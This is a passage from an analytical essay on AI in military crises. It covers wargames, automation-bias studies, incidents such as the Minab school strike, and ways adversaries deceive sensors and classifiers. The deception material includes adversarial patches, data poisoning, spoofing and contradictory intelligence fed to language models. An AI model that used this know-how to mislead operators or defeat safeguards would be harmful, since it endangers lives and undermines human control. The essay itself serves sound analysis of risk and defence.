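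In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. Over 60% of the players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in strategy or in the severity of their responses, but the players who knew about Purple's AI chose more of the mildest signals (10 against 4) and fewer medium-strength ones (36% of their responses against 60%).

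In the second round, Purple attacked an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green military advisers. Players had to choose a military response and say which part of Purple's network it should affect. The groups' choices again did not differ significantly, but their discussions did. Players who knew about Purple's AI talked about attacking its decision systems, to slow the crisis down and make it harder for Purple to retaliate at machine speed, while those who did not know preferred to attack Purple's weapons.

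The third round complicates the finding that AI made no difference. Purple's conventional attacks now reached Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. The two groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk, but the players who did not know about Purple's AI chose significantly stronger conventional attacks, hoping to end the fighting. CSIS suggests this could be a new form of inadvertent escalation, in which a government tests a rival's forces to find out what their AI can do.

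The sample was too small to support firm conclusions. An even split would put 14 or 15 people in each group. Suppose 30% of all such officials would choose a severe response if they knew about a rival's AI, and 60% if they did not. A comparison between groups this small would miss that large difference more than half the time, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that there was none. The players also talked in groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers. The significant result in the third round could also be due to chance. CSIS reported about six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5% level have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

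Even with a larger sample, the games could not have tested flash war, because they did not vary speed. People chose Green's moves, and Purple's were fixed in advance, so no automated weapon on one side could respond to a weapon on the other. In terms of the model, the experiment measured whether people chose a larger *a* when they knew less about a rival's AI. It held *b* fixed and gave people time to think before every move. Because Purple escalated whatever Green did, the games also could not show whether restraint would have ended the crisis. They are evidence about how uncertainty over AI affects experienced officials, but they neither support nor refute RAND's finding about speed.

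Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has run games in which players decide whether to switch on an automated defence. In one game in autumn 2025, Keating's team played senior Chinese military officials during a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan. A naval commander asked for permission to activate an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and fire in response to threats. The hub had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in ten decisions would be 40%.

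The team switched the hub on but required a human to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the game, the hub malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing several people. American ships then began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the players were close to war. Every group in the game kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

The malfunction was scripted, so the game can't show how often such a system would fail. The game also concerns accidental escalation, since one machine exceeded its authority and people made the decisions that followed. It does offer modest evidence against one part of the flash-war argument, because the players would not let the machine fire on its own even with American forces closing in. But they were policy staff in a Washington conference room, and a captain with missiles approaching might choose differently.

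Researchers could get firmer results by running the same game many times, as Schneider has with an older one. According to *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an Atlantic article, people such as former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers have played her 2018 simulation of a fast nuclear crisis 115 times. A similar series on flash war could give both sides automated weapons that react within seconds in half the games and within hours in the rest. If an outcome occurred in 30% of the games in one half and 60% in the other, a series of 115 games would detect the difference about nine times in ten, counting each game as one observation.

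In two newer games, AI stands in for the people who make decisions, so neither tests how automated weapons react to each other. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game with NATO defence attachés to see whether AI could act as a realistic opponent. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used AI players for two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute.

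### Real exchanges of fire

There is no well-documented case of a flash war. Machines already fight machines, for instance when a ship's automatic gun shoots down a missile, but that exchange normally ends at once because the missile cannot fire back. A flash war would need automated forces on both sides that could keep responding to each other's attacks.

The nearest real cases are chains of retaliation that began with a drone. On 10 February 2018, an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel, which shot it down and then attacked the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that attack. Israel responded by striking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened. The Forge describes this as uncontrolled escalation and attributes it to the use of a drone, arguing that Iran would probably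 not have risked a pilot.

Each step in that chain was larger than the one before, so *a* × *b* was well above 1 for a while. But people ordered the attacks, and nothing suggests that one side's machines were responding automatically to the other's. So replies can escalate without AI. The slow pace of the exchange helped, because it gave Russia time to step in. If the same sequence had taken twenty seconds, diplomats could not have intervened until it was over.

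Keating describes the brief 2025 war between India and Pakistan as probably the first between nuclear-armed rivals in which both sides used AI-augmented weapons. It is somewhat reassuring that it did not become a flash war, although "AI-augmented" weapons may not have been allowed to fire automatically. Misinformation on social media, some of it made with AI, pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions. This feedback works through public opinion and takes hours or days.

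A close call in 2026 also involved human decisions. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce a false intelligence report. It indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The danger arose from AI use on the US side alone and did not require a Chinese automated system to react.

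Armed forces can learn more before a war starts, because drones from rival countries already operate near each other. Each country could use its own records to measure how strongly its automated systems respond when another aircraft approaches or jams them. Neither could calculate *a* × *b* without the other's records, which rivals are unlikely to share. But a government that found its drones regularly responding 1.5 times as strongly as the action that provoked them would know that its rival had to respond less than 0.67 times as strongly to keep an exchange from growing, and it could change its own software first.

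## Do human operators catch the machine's mistakes?

A person who supervises automated forces can prevent escalation only by noticing when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over contrary evidence, leads to two kinds of mistake, which psychologists call errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, an operator misses something because the machine raised no alarm. The officer at the coastal battery would make this mistake if she overlooked a missile on her radar because the software had not marked it. In an error of commission, an operator follows the machine's bad advice. The officer would do this if the software labelled an airliner as a missile and she fired, although its height and course were those of an airliner.

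Firing at an airliner is the more obvious way to turn a crisis into a war, but omissions can matter too. For example, the software could report only threats, and nobody would notice that the rival's ships had turned back.

### Simulated flights with an imperfect aid

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits long before armed forces adopted machine learning. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Aviation Today (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers took part, all with flight instruments and half with the computer's help as well. The computer was very reliable but sometimes wrong, and anyone who checked the instruments, which were always right, could have caught its mistakes.

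The students who relied on instruments alone did better than those who also had the computer. Those with the computer missed events that it failed to report, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and the instruments. According to Aviation Today, their response rate was far lower than that of the students without it.

Pilots still have good reason to fly with computers. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared performance on identical events and found that having an aid caused people to miss events it failed to report, but modestly improved their performance on all the events where it made no error. Suppose a crew working alone would notice 900 of 1,000 events. With an aid that correctly reports 990 of them, the crew notices 95% of those 990 but only half of the ten the aid misses. The crew's total rises to about 945, but it catches only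 five of the ten events the aid misses, instead of the nine it would have caught alone. An armed force that looked only at the average would be pleased with the system, even though its operators had become worse at catching the machine's mistakes.

A second operator may not help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested two-person crews, who made errors of commission and omission as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This is understandable, because when an alarm is missing, people have no recommendation to question.

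Experienced operators may also miss the machine's mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in simulated flights and found that telling them they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been there. After a clash at sea, an officer might therefore sincerely but wrongly report that the radar had confirmed the software's warning.

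### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Participants practised five times without a time limit, then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

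People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. They changed their answers after its advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5, and people who can barely do a task are often wise to take advice. The far end of the curve also depends on unusual people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

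Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the visible parts of the aircraft were enough to identify it, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong, about 8% of cadets and 18% of the public followed it.

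The cadets also responded sensibly to information about testing. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6% of the time when they read that testing was still going on. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

An error rate of 8% is encouraging for one decision but less so for a whole crisis. If ten crews each received one wrong identification and decided independently, there would be about a 57% chance that at least one would follow it. The real figure could be higher, because the cadets had to answer before they saw the AI's answer. An operator whose screen already shows the label "hostile" has no earlier judgment to compare with it. On the other hand, experienced officers might do better than cadets, who had volunteered for a little course credit. The experiment could not measure errors of omission.

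Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's good advice. By their count, cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. These figures are probably much too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and 44% of those rounds came with AI advice, which should give about 519 trials with advice in total. They counted 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected its advice. Since the cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, this must have happened often.

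### The Patriot incidents and the USS Vincennes

Real crews have made both kinds of misjudgment, with fatal results. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. One of the aircraft was a British Tornado.

Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that led Patriot missiles to hit their own side. The Patriot's automated tracking and identification equipment, which is supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, made an error. Because established practice favoured the automatic settings, the error was likely to lead to a launch unless somebody stepped in. The operators trusted the identification too much to do so. They were only the last part of the chain, because their organisation had largely decided how far to trust the machine before any aircraft appeared.

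The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. But the crew, who were under extreme stress, believed it was hostile and acted on their own judgment instead of the system's information.

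Kahn and colleagues treat this as an example of algorithm aversion, but people can also misread a correct display without distrusting it. A clearer screen could help prevent a repeat if the crew misread the data, but not if they refused to believe it. In either case, an order to be more sceptical of computers would not have helped the passengers of Flight 655, though it might have saved the aircraft in Iraq.

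### AI's part in the Minab school strike

The strike on the girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is harder to classify, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry and most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials. These officials largely agree on the basic mistake. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian naval base, and officers at US Central Command had set the missile's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) reported, from its own sources, that an intelligence error was the probable cause.

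The information needed to avoid the strike existed. Satellite images show that a wall separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The school also had its own website. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the relevant computer systems did not communicate with each other.

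None of this required AI, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. Later reports give AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported that the Maven targeting system had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In September, Bloomberg also described the findings of the unreleased Pentagon review, which Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises as flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

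These accounts can all be true. If a database wrongly listed the school as part of the base, software that used the database could recommend the school as a target, and the recommendation would look correct to a reviewer who checked the same database. Semafor makes a similar point, that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Like the second sensor in the earlier warning example, a human check adds little if it relies on the same faulty source as the software. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision to strike. He may well be right, but that person may have had no way to discover the mistake.

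Officials may also have ignored a correct warning. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If this account and Bloomberg's are both accurate, officials accepted the software's recommendation but ignored its warning about the data. Haste would explain this better than a general trust or distrust of machines.

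The public record does not establish how long anyone spent reviewing the school as a target, whether the platform with the alerts was Maven, or whether officers would have chosen the same target without AI. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the inquiry in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would not release it before the 3 November elections. So far, there is strong evidence that outdated intelligence was a cause, and reasonable but second-hand evidence that over-reliance on AI was too.

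Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun to use AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The wider use of AI makes some sense, because software that compared old and new satellite images might have found the wall, though this would have helped only if somebody had acted on the result.

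### Advisers who trusted people more than machines

Senior officials with time to talk may be more sceptical of AI than busy operators. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation. Players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. As the exercise went on, AI took over more work in the nuclear command system, first combining data, then supporting decisions and finally targeting.

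The players had more confidence in human sources than in machines. Some argued that officials learn from experience how much to doubt a human source but have no similar experience with algorithms, and that a person can explain a conclusion in a way a machine cannot. They also wanted better statistics on the systems' accuracy. The AI researchers among the players asked whether the imaginary systems were realistic, while the policy specialists tended to distrust whatever they found hard to understand. Several players warned that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence.

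Such distrust can lead advisers to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time about whether an alarm is real, a human source is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, advisers who always side with the human source would be wrong about 83% of the time.

The exercise cannot show whether its players made this mistake, because the systems were fictional and had no real record of accuracy. Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the size of the difference in confidence, and they think a group with less technical knowledge would probably have produced very different results. Officials have also had far more contact with AI since early 2023. But the finding is compatible with the flight experiments. The students in the simulator had other tasks and could save effort by relying on the computer, whereas the players' task was to discuss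 whether to believe it. An official who distrusts AI in a meeting might therefore still follow it during an alert.

### How trust changes with experience

Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that trust in a new technology often passes through three stages. At first, enthusiasm leads people to trust it too much, which makes automation bias likely. Accidents and disappointments then lead them to trust it too little (the trust gap). With enough knowledge and experience, their trust comes to match its performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. He expects the first stage to be the most dangerous for strategic stability, because governments might rely on weak warning software or take risks based on surveillance that works less well than they think.

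As an example of the trust gap, Horowitz cites survey research from almost a decade ago, which found that soldiers who call for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities. He also acknowledges that some technologies never have a period of hype, and that an early accident can turn an organisation against a useful system.

People in the same armed force can have different levels of experience with AI. The number of Maven users roughly doubled between January and September 2026, so around half of them had used it for less than nine months. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve applies to soldiers, many of these newcomers may have had just enough experience to trust the system too much.

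Calibration also requires people to find out when the machine was wrong. Targeting officers can often learn what a missile hit. Officers who watch for nuclear attacks see many false alarms but no real attacks. They can therefore learn how often their software raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss an attack.

Software updates make it harder for operators to learn a program's faults. Suppose a program makes a particular mistake once in every 100 uses. An officer would need about 300 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the developer replaced the program after every 100 uses, the officer would have more than a one-in-three chance of not seeing the mistake before the next version arrived, perhaps with different faults. Horowitz's third stage may therefore not last when software changes often.

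### What approval is worth in a few seconds

The time available to check a target depends on how many people share the work. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. If each person worked 12 hours a day and the team handled 1,000 targets a day, a team of 2,000 could spend 24 hours of combined work on each target, while a team of 20 could spend about 14 minutes. The smaller team may find targets just as well, but it has much less time to catch mistakes, such as a school wrongly identified as a target.

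Giving operators more time would not correct a bad policy. Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli program that helps identify suspected combatants in Gaza, claimed that operators had only seconds to approve a target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected how much certainty commanders required. A commander who accepts a 10% chance of error for each target should expect about ten mistakes in every 100 targets, even if every operator follows the rules.

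In air defence, however, operators sometimes have only seconds to decide. Suppose software labels 1,000 objects as hostile and is wrong about 50 of them. An officer with plenty of time stops 25 of the 50 mistakes, but also wrongly holds fire against 19 of the 950 real threats. With seven seconds per decision, she stops only five mistakes and still holds fire against 19 real threats. Requiring her approval is then worthwhile only if shooting at a harmless object is at least about four times as bad as failing to shoot at a real threat.

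Human approval is probably not worth keeping for a ship under missile attack in wartime. In a standoff where nobody has yet fired, one wrong shot could start a war, so even this weak check may be worth keeping. A navy could therefore reasonably require human approval during a crisis and drop it once a battle had begun. But the human catches only one error in ten, so it would be a mistake to accept less reliable software because a human will check it.

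Nobody can gather much new evidence in seven seconds, so an officer can add something only if she already knows a relevant fact that the software lacks, as Petrov did when he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. An officer who has followed the crisis for days and knows which flights are due is in a better position to object than one who has just come on duty. Armed forces could measure the difference by inserting false labels into exercises without warning and counting how many each officer rejects.

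## What happens when an adversary deceives sensors and decision systems?

An officer who catches one false label in ten may be an adequate check if the software's mistakes are rare and random, but an opponent can choose the mistake and its timing. Suppose the software at the coastal battery identifies 99% of objects correctly in tests, but a rival has found a drone shape that the software always labels as a missile. The rival can send that drone when the crisis is most tense. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform against someone trying to fool it.

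*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) distinguishes deception that leaves the enemy unsure what to believe from deception that makes the enemy confident of something false. A rival could fill the battery's radar screen with contacts that come and go, which might leave the commander unable to decide. It could also show the radar one convincing dummy missile, which might lead her to fire.

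### How an opponent can game a system

Decoys are the oldest way to deceive sensors. A crude decoy only has to look right from a distance, but a good one may also need to match the real target's heat, radar echo and radio traffic, because the enemy compares several sensors. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), one Chinese company advertises full-sized inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts that soldiers can control remotely.

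Spoofing imitates a signal instead of an object. A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, so a transmitter that sends stronger imitations can shift the position the receiver reports. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, so a copy of the echo that arrives 10 microseconds late makes an object appear 1.5 km too far away. In a standoff at sea, a frigate whose navigation receiver was spoofed could cross a disputed line while its crew believed they were still on their own side.

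Ship-tracking data can be false. In June 2021, public data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed it in port at Odesa. Less than a week later the ship did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots.

An opponent can also alter an input slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Classifiers react to patterns that people do not notice, so an attacker can calculate small changes that make a chosen label more likely. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describe an experiment in which changes too small for people to see made a program put an image in whatever category the attacker wanted. They add that the attacker does not need access to the trained program, so keeping the software secret is not a complete defence.

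Poisoning corrupts what a program learns during training. Geist and Lohn note that insiders or outside hackers could replace the training data, and that attackers could plant false examples in public data. A rival can also set false precedents through its own behaviour. Suppose software raises an alarm only when a patrol comes more than 10% closer to the coast than the closest patrol of the previous month. A rival whose patrols started 100 km away and came 9% closer each month would be about 32 km from the coast after a year without triggering an alarm. Nuclear warning software would be harder to mislead this way because it learns largely from simulated attacks, though hackers might try to corrupt the simulator.

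False reports and images can also mislead decision-support systems. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which hackers slip AI-generated satellite images into an opponent's intelligence collection, so that its commanders underestimate the forces in an area and lose a battle there. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine language models handle conflicting information, using 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. When 40% of the intelligence was contradictory, the best model's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The scenarios were tactical, and the conflicting reports came from the test's designers. An enemy who had studied the model might do more damage, although human planners would also do worse with contradictory reports.

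A rival can exploit a response rule even when every sensor and program works correctly. A rival that knows an air-defence battery fires at any aircraft within 10 km can fly bombers 11 km away all day. It can also send an empty drone to 9 km, so that the battery fires the first shot and reveals its position. Geist and Lohn recognise this problem in one of their more hopeful ideas, sharing a nuclear decision-support algorithm with the adversary. Both sides would know what might trigger a response, which should reduce miscalculation, but the adversary could then safely do anything just short of those triggers. The publicly known tripwires that Sacks describes would have the same weakness.

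### Printed patterns in the laboratory and outdoors

Most of the recent research on fooling classifiers concerns adversarial patches, printed patterns that stop a program from recognising the object they cover. Researchers usually design a patch on a computer and test it by pasting it into digital images. To work in the field, the patch must also fool the classifier after being printed, from a distance, in changing light and at awkward camera angles.

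Many adversarial patches that work digitally are much less effective when printed and placed in real scenes. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested patches on two object-detection programs, which had average confidence scores of 0.96 and 0.98 on clean images. Digital patches cut these scores to 0.55 and 0.77. When the same patches were printed and placed in real scenes, the programs still detected the objects, with average scores of 0.88 and 0.93.

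Distance also weakens adversarial patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) measured a detector's average precision, which combines how many objects it finds with how often it is right. Average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres. A drone would usually be much further away.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicles seen from above. They limited the decals to colours that a particular printer could reproduce, to the size of a vehicle's flat panels and to details a camera could still see from altitude. In simulated views from almost directly overhead, a decal's success rate against one program that outlines vehicles was 69% from 19–30 metres but only 4% from 50–63 metres. Decals had little effect on programs that detect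 vehicles, succeeding at most 2.6 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal of the same size. Many studies omit that comparison, so some of the success they report may come simply from covering part of the vehicle.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, put it on two model cars and photographed them from scaled-down heights. The decal fooled a detector in none of the 21 usable pairs of photographs. This result offers limited reassurance, because with only 21 attempts the true success rate could be as high as 13.3%, and the test used the kind of detector that the decals had hardly affected in simulation. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against applying the result to full-sized vehicles outdoors.

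Some physical tests have gone better for the attacker. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed patches for full-sized cars. In digital tests, strips placed around the car worked best, cutting the detector's score by about 86%. In real scenes, a patch on the roof worked better, cutting the score by roughly 66–80%. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66–73% for camouflage on a 1:18 model vehicle. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that its patches kept working after printing, but one of its two experiments used photographs of printed pictures that already contained the patches, which is much easier than fooling a camera that sees a real patch on a road.

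These results differ partly because the researchers attacked different programs and defined success differently. Woo and Lee also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, which an enemy rarely would. Armed forces can also combine cameras with radar and heat sensors, which a printed pattern may not fool. But a large military laboratory could spend far more than a university on designing a patch. For now, a government would be unwise to rely on printed patterns to protect its missile launchers. A trial on full-sized vehicles, with drones at normal operating height and a detector unknown to the attacker, would provide much better evidence.

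### Deception on the battlefield

Ordinary decoys have a better record. Defense One describes a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue Force appeared to destroy the Red Force's artillery. The Red commander had spread decoy guns across the range, along with equipment that imitated the signatures of real units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected the decoys as targets, and when Blue fired at them, it revealed where its own guns were. By the time controllers halted the exercise, Blue had lost more than half of its artillery units.

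The story comes from the winning commander, who had an obvious reason to present it favourably. It is also unclear from the story whether human analysts without AI would have avoided the trap. But China's armed forces take the lesson seriously. Their writers describe "counter-AI warfare" against an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power, including swamping computers with noise to slow decisions. They also want their own officers to practise recognising bad advice from a machine.

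Before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. Dozens of uncrewed vehicles, supported by drones, then attacked elsewhere and captured part of a Russian trench. The recordings deceived soldiers, not software. Ukrainian officials also said in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, but nobody outside the Russian forces knows whether people or programs chose those targets.

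Nobody can calculate a success rate for deception from cases like these. Ryan and Singer write that of the tens of thousands of public reports on lessons from Ukraine, only a handful examine deception. Armies tend to publicise the tricks that worked, while failed ones attract little attention and the best may still be secret. Many Iranian missile launchers survived in 2026, which shows how hard it is to destroy a concealed force but not how often decoys fool AI-assisted targeting.

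Deception may also be less effective in a crisis than its wartime success suggests. Blue's commander at Zhurihe already intended to fire, so the decoys only had to redirect his shots. In a standoff, a deceiver using a false target has to persuade someone to start shooting. NATO doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, advises deceivers to reinforce what the enemy already believes, because changing a belief is harder. A fake attack is therefore most likely to convince leaders who already expect a real one, like the Soviet leaders who fed slanted reports into VRYAN.

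### What one trick does to two sensors

A second sensor protects against false alarms only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given occasion is 1 in 10,000. Each sensor detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of occasions without one. The table shows the expected results over 10 million occasions, 1,000 of which are attacks.

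| Evidence | Real attacks that produce it | False alarms that produce it | Chance that an attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors both raise an alarm | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Both raise an alarm, but a deception can trip both 0.1% of the time | 980 | about 10,009 | 9% |

Because attacks are so rare, most alarms from a single sensor are false, even if the sensor is very accurate. Adding a second sensor removes nearly all of these false alarms, since both sensors would have to fail at once by coincidence. A deception that triggers both sensors brings the false alarms back and makes the second sensor almost worthless. Even rare deception can do this. For more than 90% of the alarms raised by both sensors to be real, the deception would have to happen on fewer than about one occasion in 100,000.

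When two sensors both report an attack, coincidental false alarms are so unlikely that leaders mainly have to judge whether they are seeing an attack or a trick. If an attack and a trick were equally likely beforehand, the chance of an attack is about 50%. The effect of deception therefore changes during a crisis. If leaders already put the chance of an attack at 10%, a trick that works 0.1% of the time hardly matters, and two alarms still mean a 99% chance of attack. But rivals also have more reason to deceive each other during a crisis, and if the chance of a trick rose to 10% as well, the chance of an attack after two alarms would fall to about 52%.

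The danger depends heavily on whether leaders know about the deception. In the last row of the table, unaware leaders would believe an attack is 99% likely when the true figure is 9%. With the 40% threshold from the earlier first-strike example, they would strike. Leaders who know about the deception would wait, but they would also wait during a real attack, because it would look exactly the same.

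An opponent can also hide an attack. Suppose leaders think there is a 10% chance that one is under way, and both sensors show nothing. Normally this would reduce the chance of an attack to about 1 in 90,000. If the opponent had a 10% chance of blinding both sensors, the chance of an attack would fall only to about 1 in 90. Clear screens would then reassure leaders far less, even if the opponent had no plans to attack.

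The numbers are invented, and real warning crews use more information than two alarms, but the example shows that a second sensor's value depends mostly on whether the same trick could fool both. An infrared satellite and a ground radar are much harder to deceive together than two satellites of the same design. The risk returns if one program combines their data before anyone sees it, because an opponent might then need to fool only that program.

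### Could a false warning start a war?

The most alarming prediction is that deceived leaders will attack. Geist and Lohn base their report on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security. Many participants feared that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI adviser by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes the resulting worry that commanders would launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants fed false information.

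A nuclear rival would rarely want to trigger a false warning of its own attack. If Russia made American sensors show a Russian attack, American retaliation would fall on Russia. A rival is more likely to cause a false warning by accident while trying to do something else. For example, it might send decoys to make an opponent waste its interceptors, and cause inadvertent escalation if the opponent's warning software reported the decoys as the first wave of a nuclear strike.

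A third party could have a motive to provoke two nuclear powers into fighting each other. Johnson (2021) revives this older idea, known as catalytic nuclear war, in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. During the Cold War, analysts mainly worried that a small or new nuclear power would set off an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson argues that AI, cyberattacks and drones give more countries and groups the means to try, and that they no longer need a nuclear weapon to do it. Leaders overloaded with information may also rely on quick, intuitive judgments, which would make them easier to mislead.

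Johnson's main example is a 2016 website report that falsely claimed Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. The case shows that a crude fake can very quickly draw a nuclear threat from a senior minister. It also shows that a fake must do much more than this to cause a war, since the tweet did not set any weapons in motion and Israel could correct the story publicly.

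In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) adds that false-flag cyber operations, fake news and deepfakes have amplified nuclear rhetoric during the war in Ukraine. No nuclear attack has followed. The 2026 incident came closer to the use of force, because the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an analyst produced a false report about it with a language model. Nobody intended that report to deceive, so a deliberate fake might have prompted at least as strong a response.

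Faking a nuclear attack would be much harder than faking a news story. An outsider would have to fool at least two kinds of sensor in one country for long enough to outlast its checks, while the accused country denied everything. It might be more practical to spread a fake threat, leave the warning system alone, and wait for an ordinary false alarm. In the example with the sensors, suppose a fake threat led officials to raise their estimate of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If a single sensor then raised a false alarm, they would put the chance of attack at 91% instead of 9%.

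Even so, the evidence for this first prediction is thin. It consists of one tweet, some heated rhetoric and a false intelligence report, along with a long record of crews recognising false alarms in time. But nobody deliberately caused the best-known of those alarms. Someone designing a fake can study past alarms and leave out the clues that exposed them, such as the implausibly small number of missiles that made Petrov suspicious.

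### Distrust and paralysis

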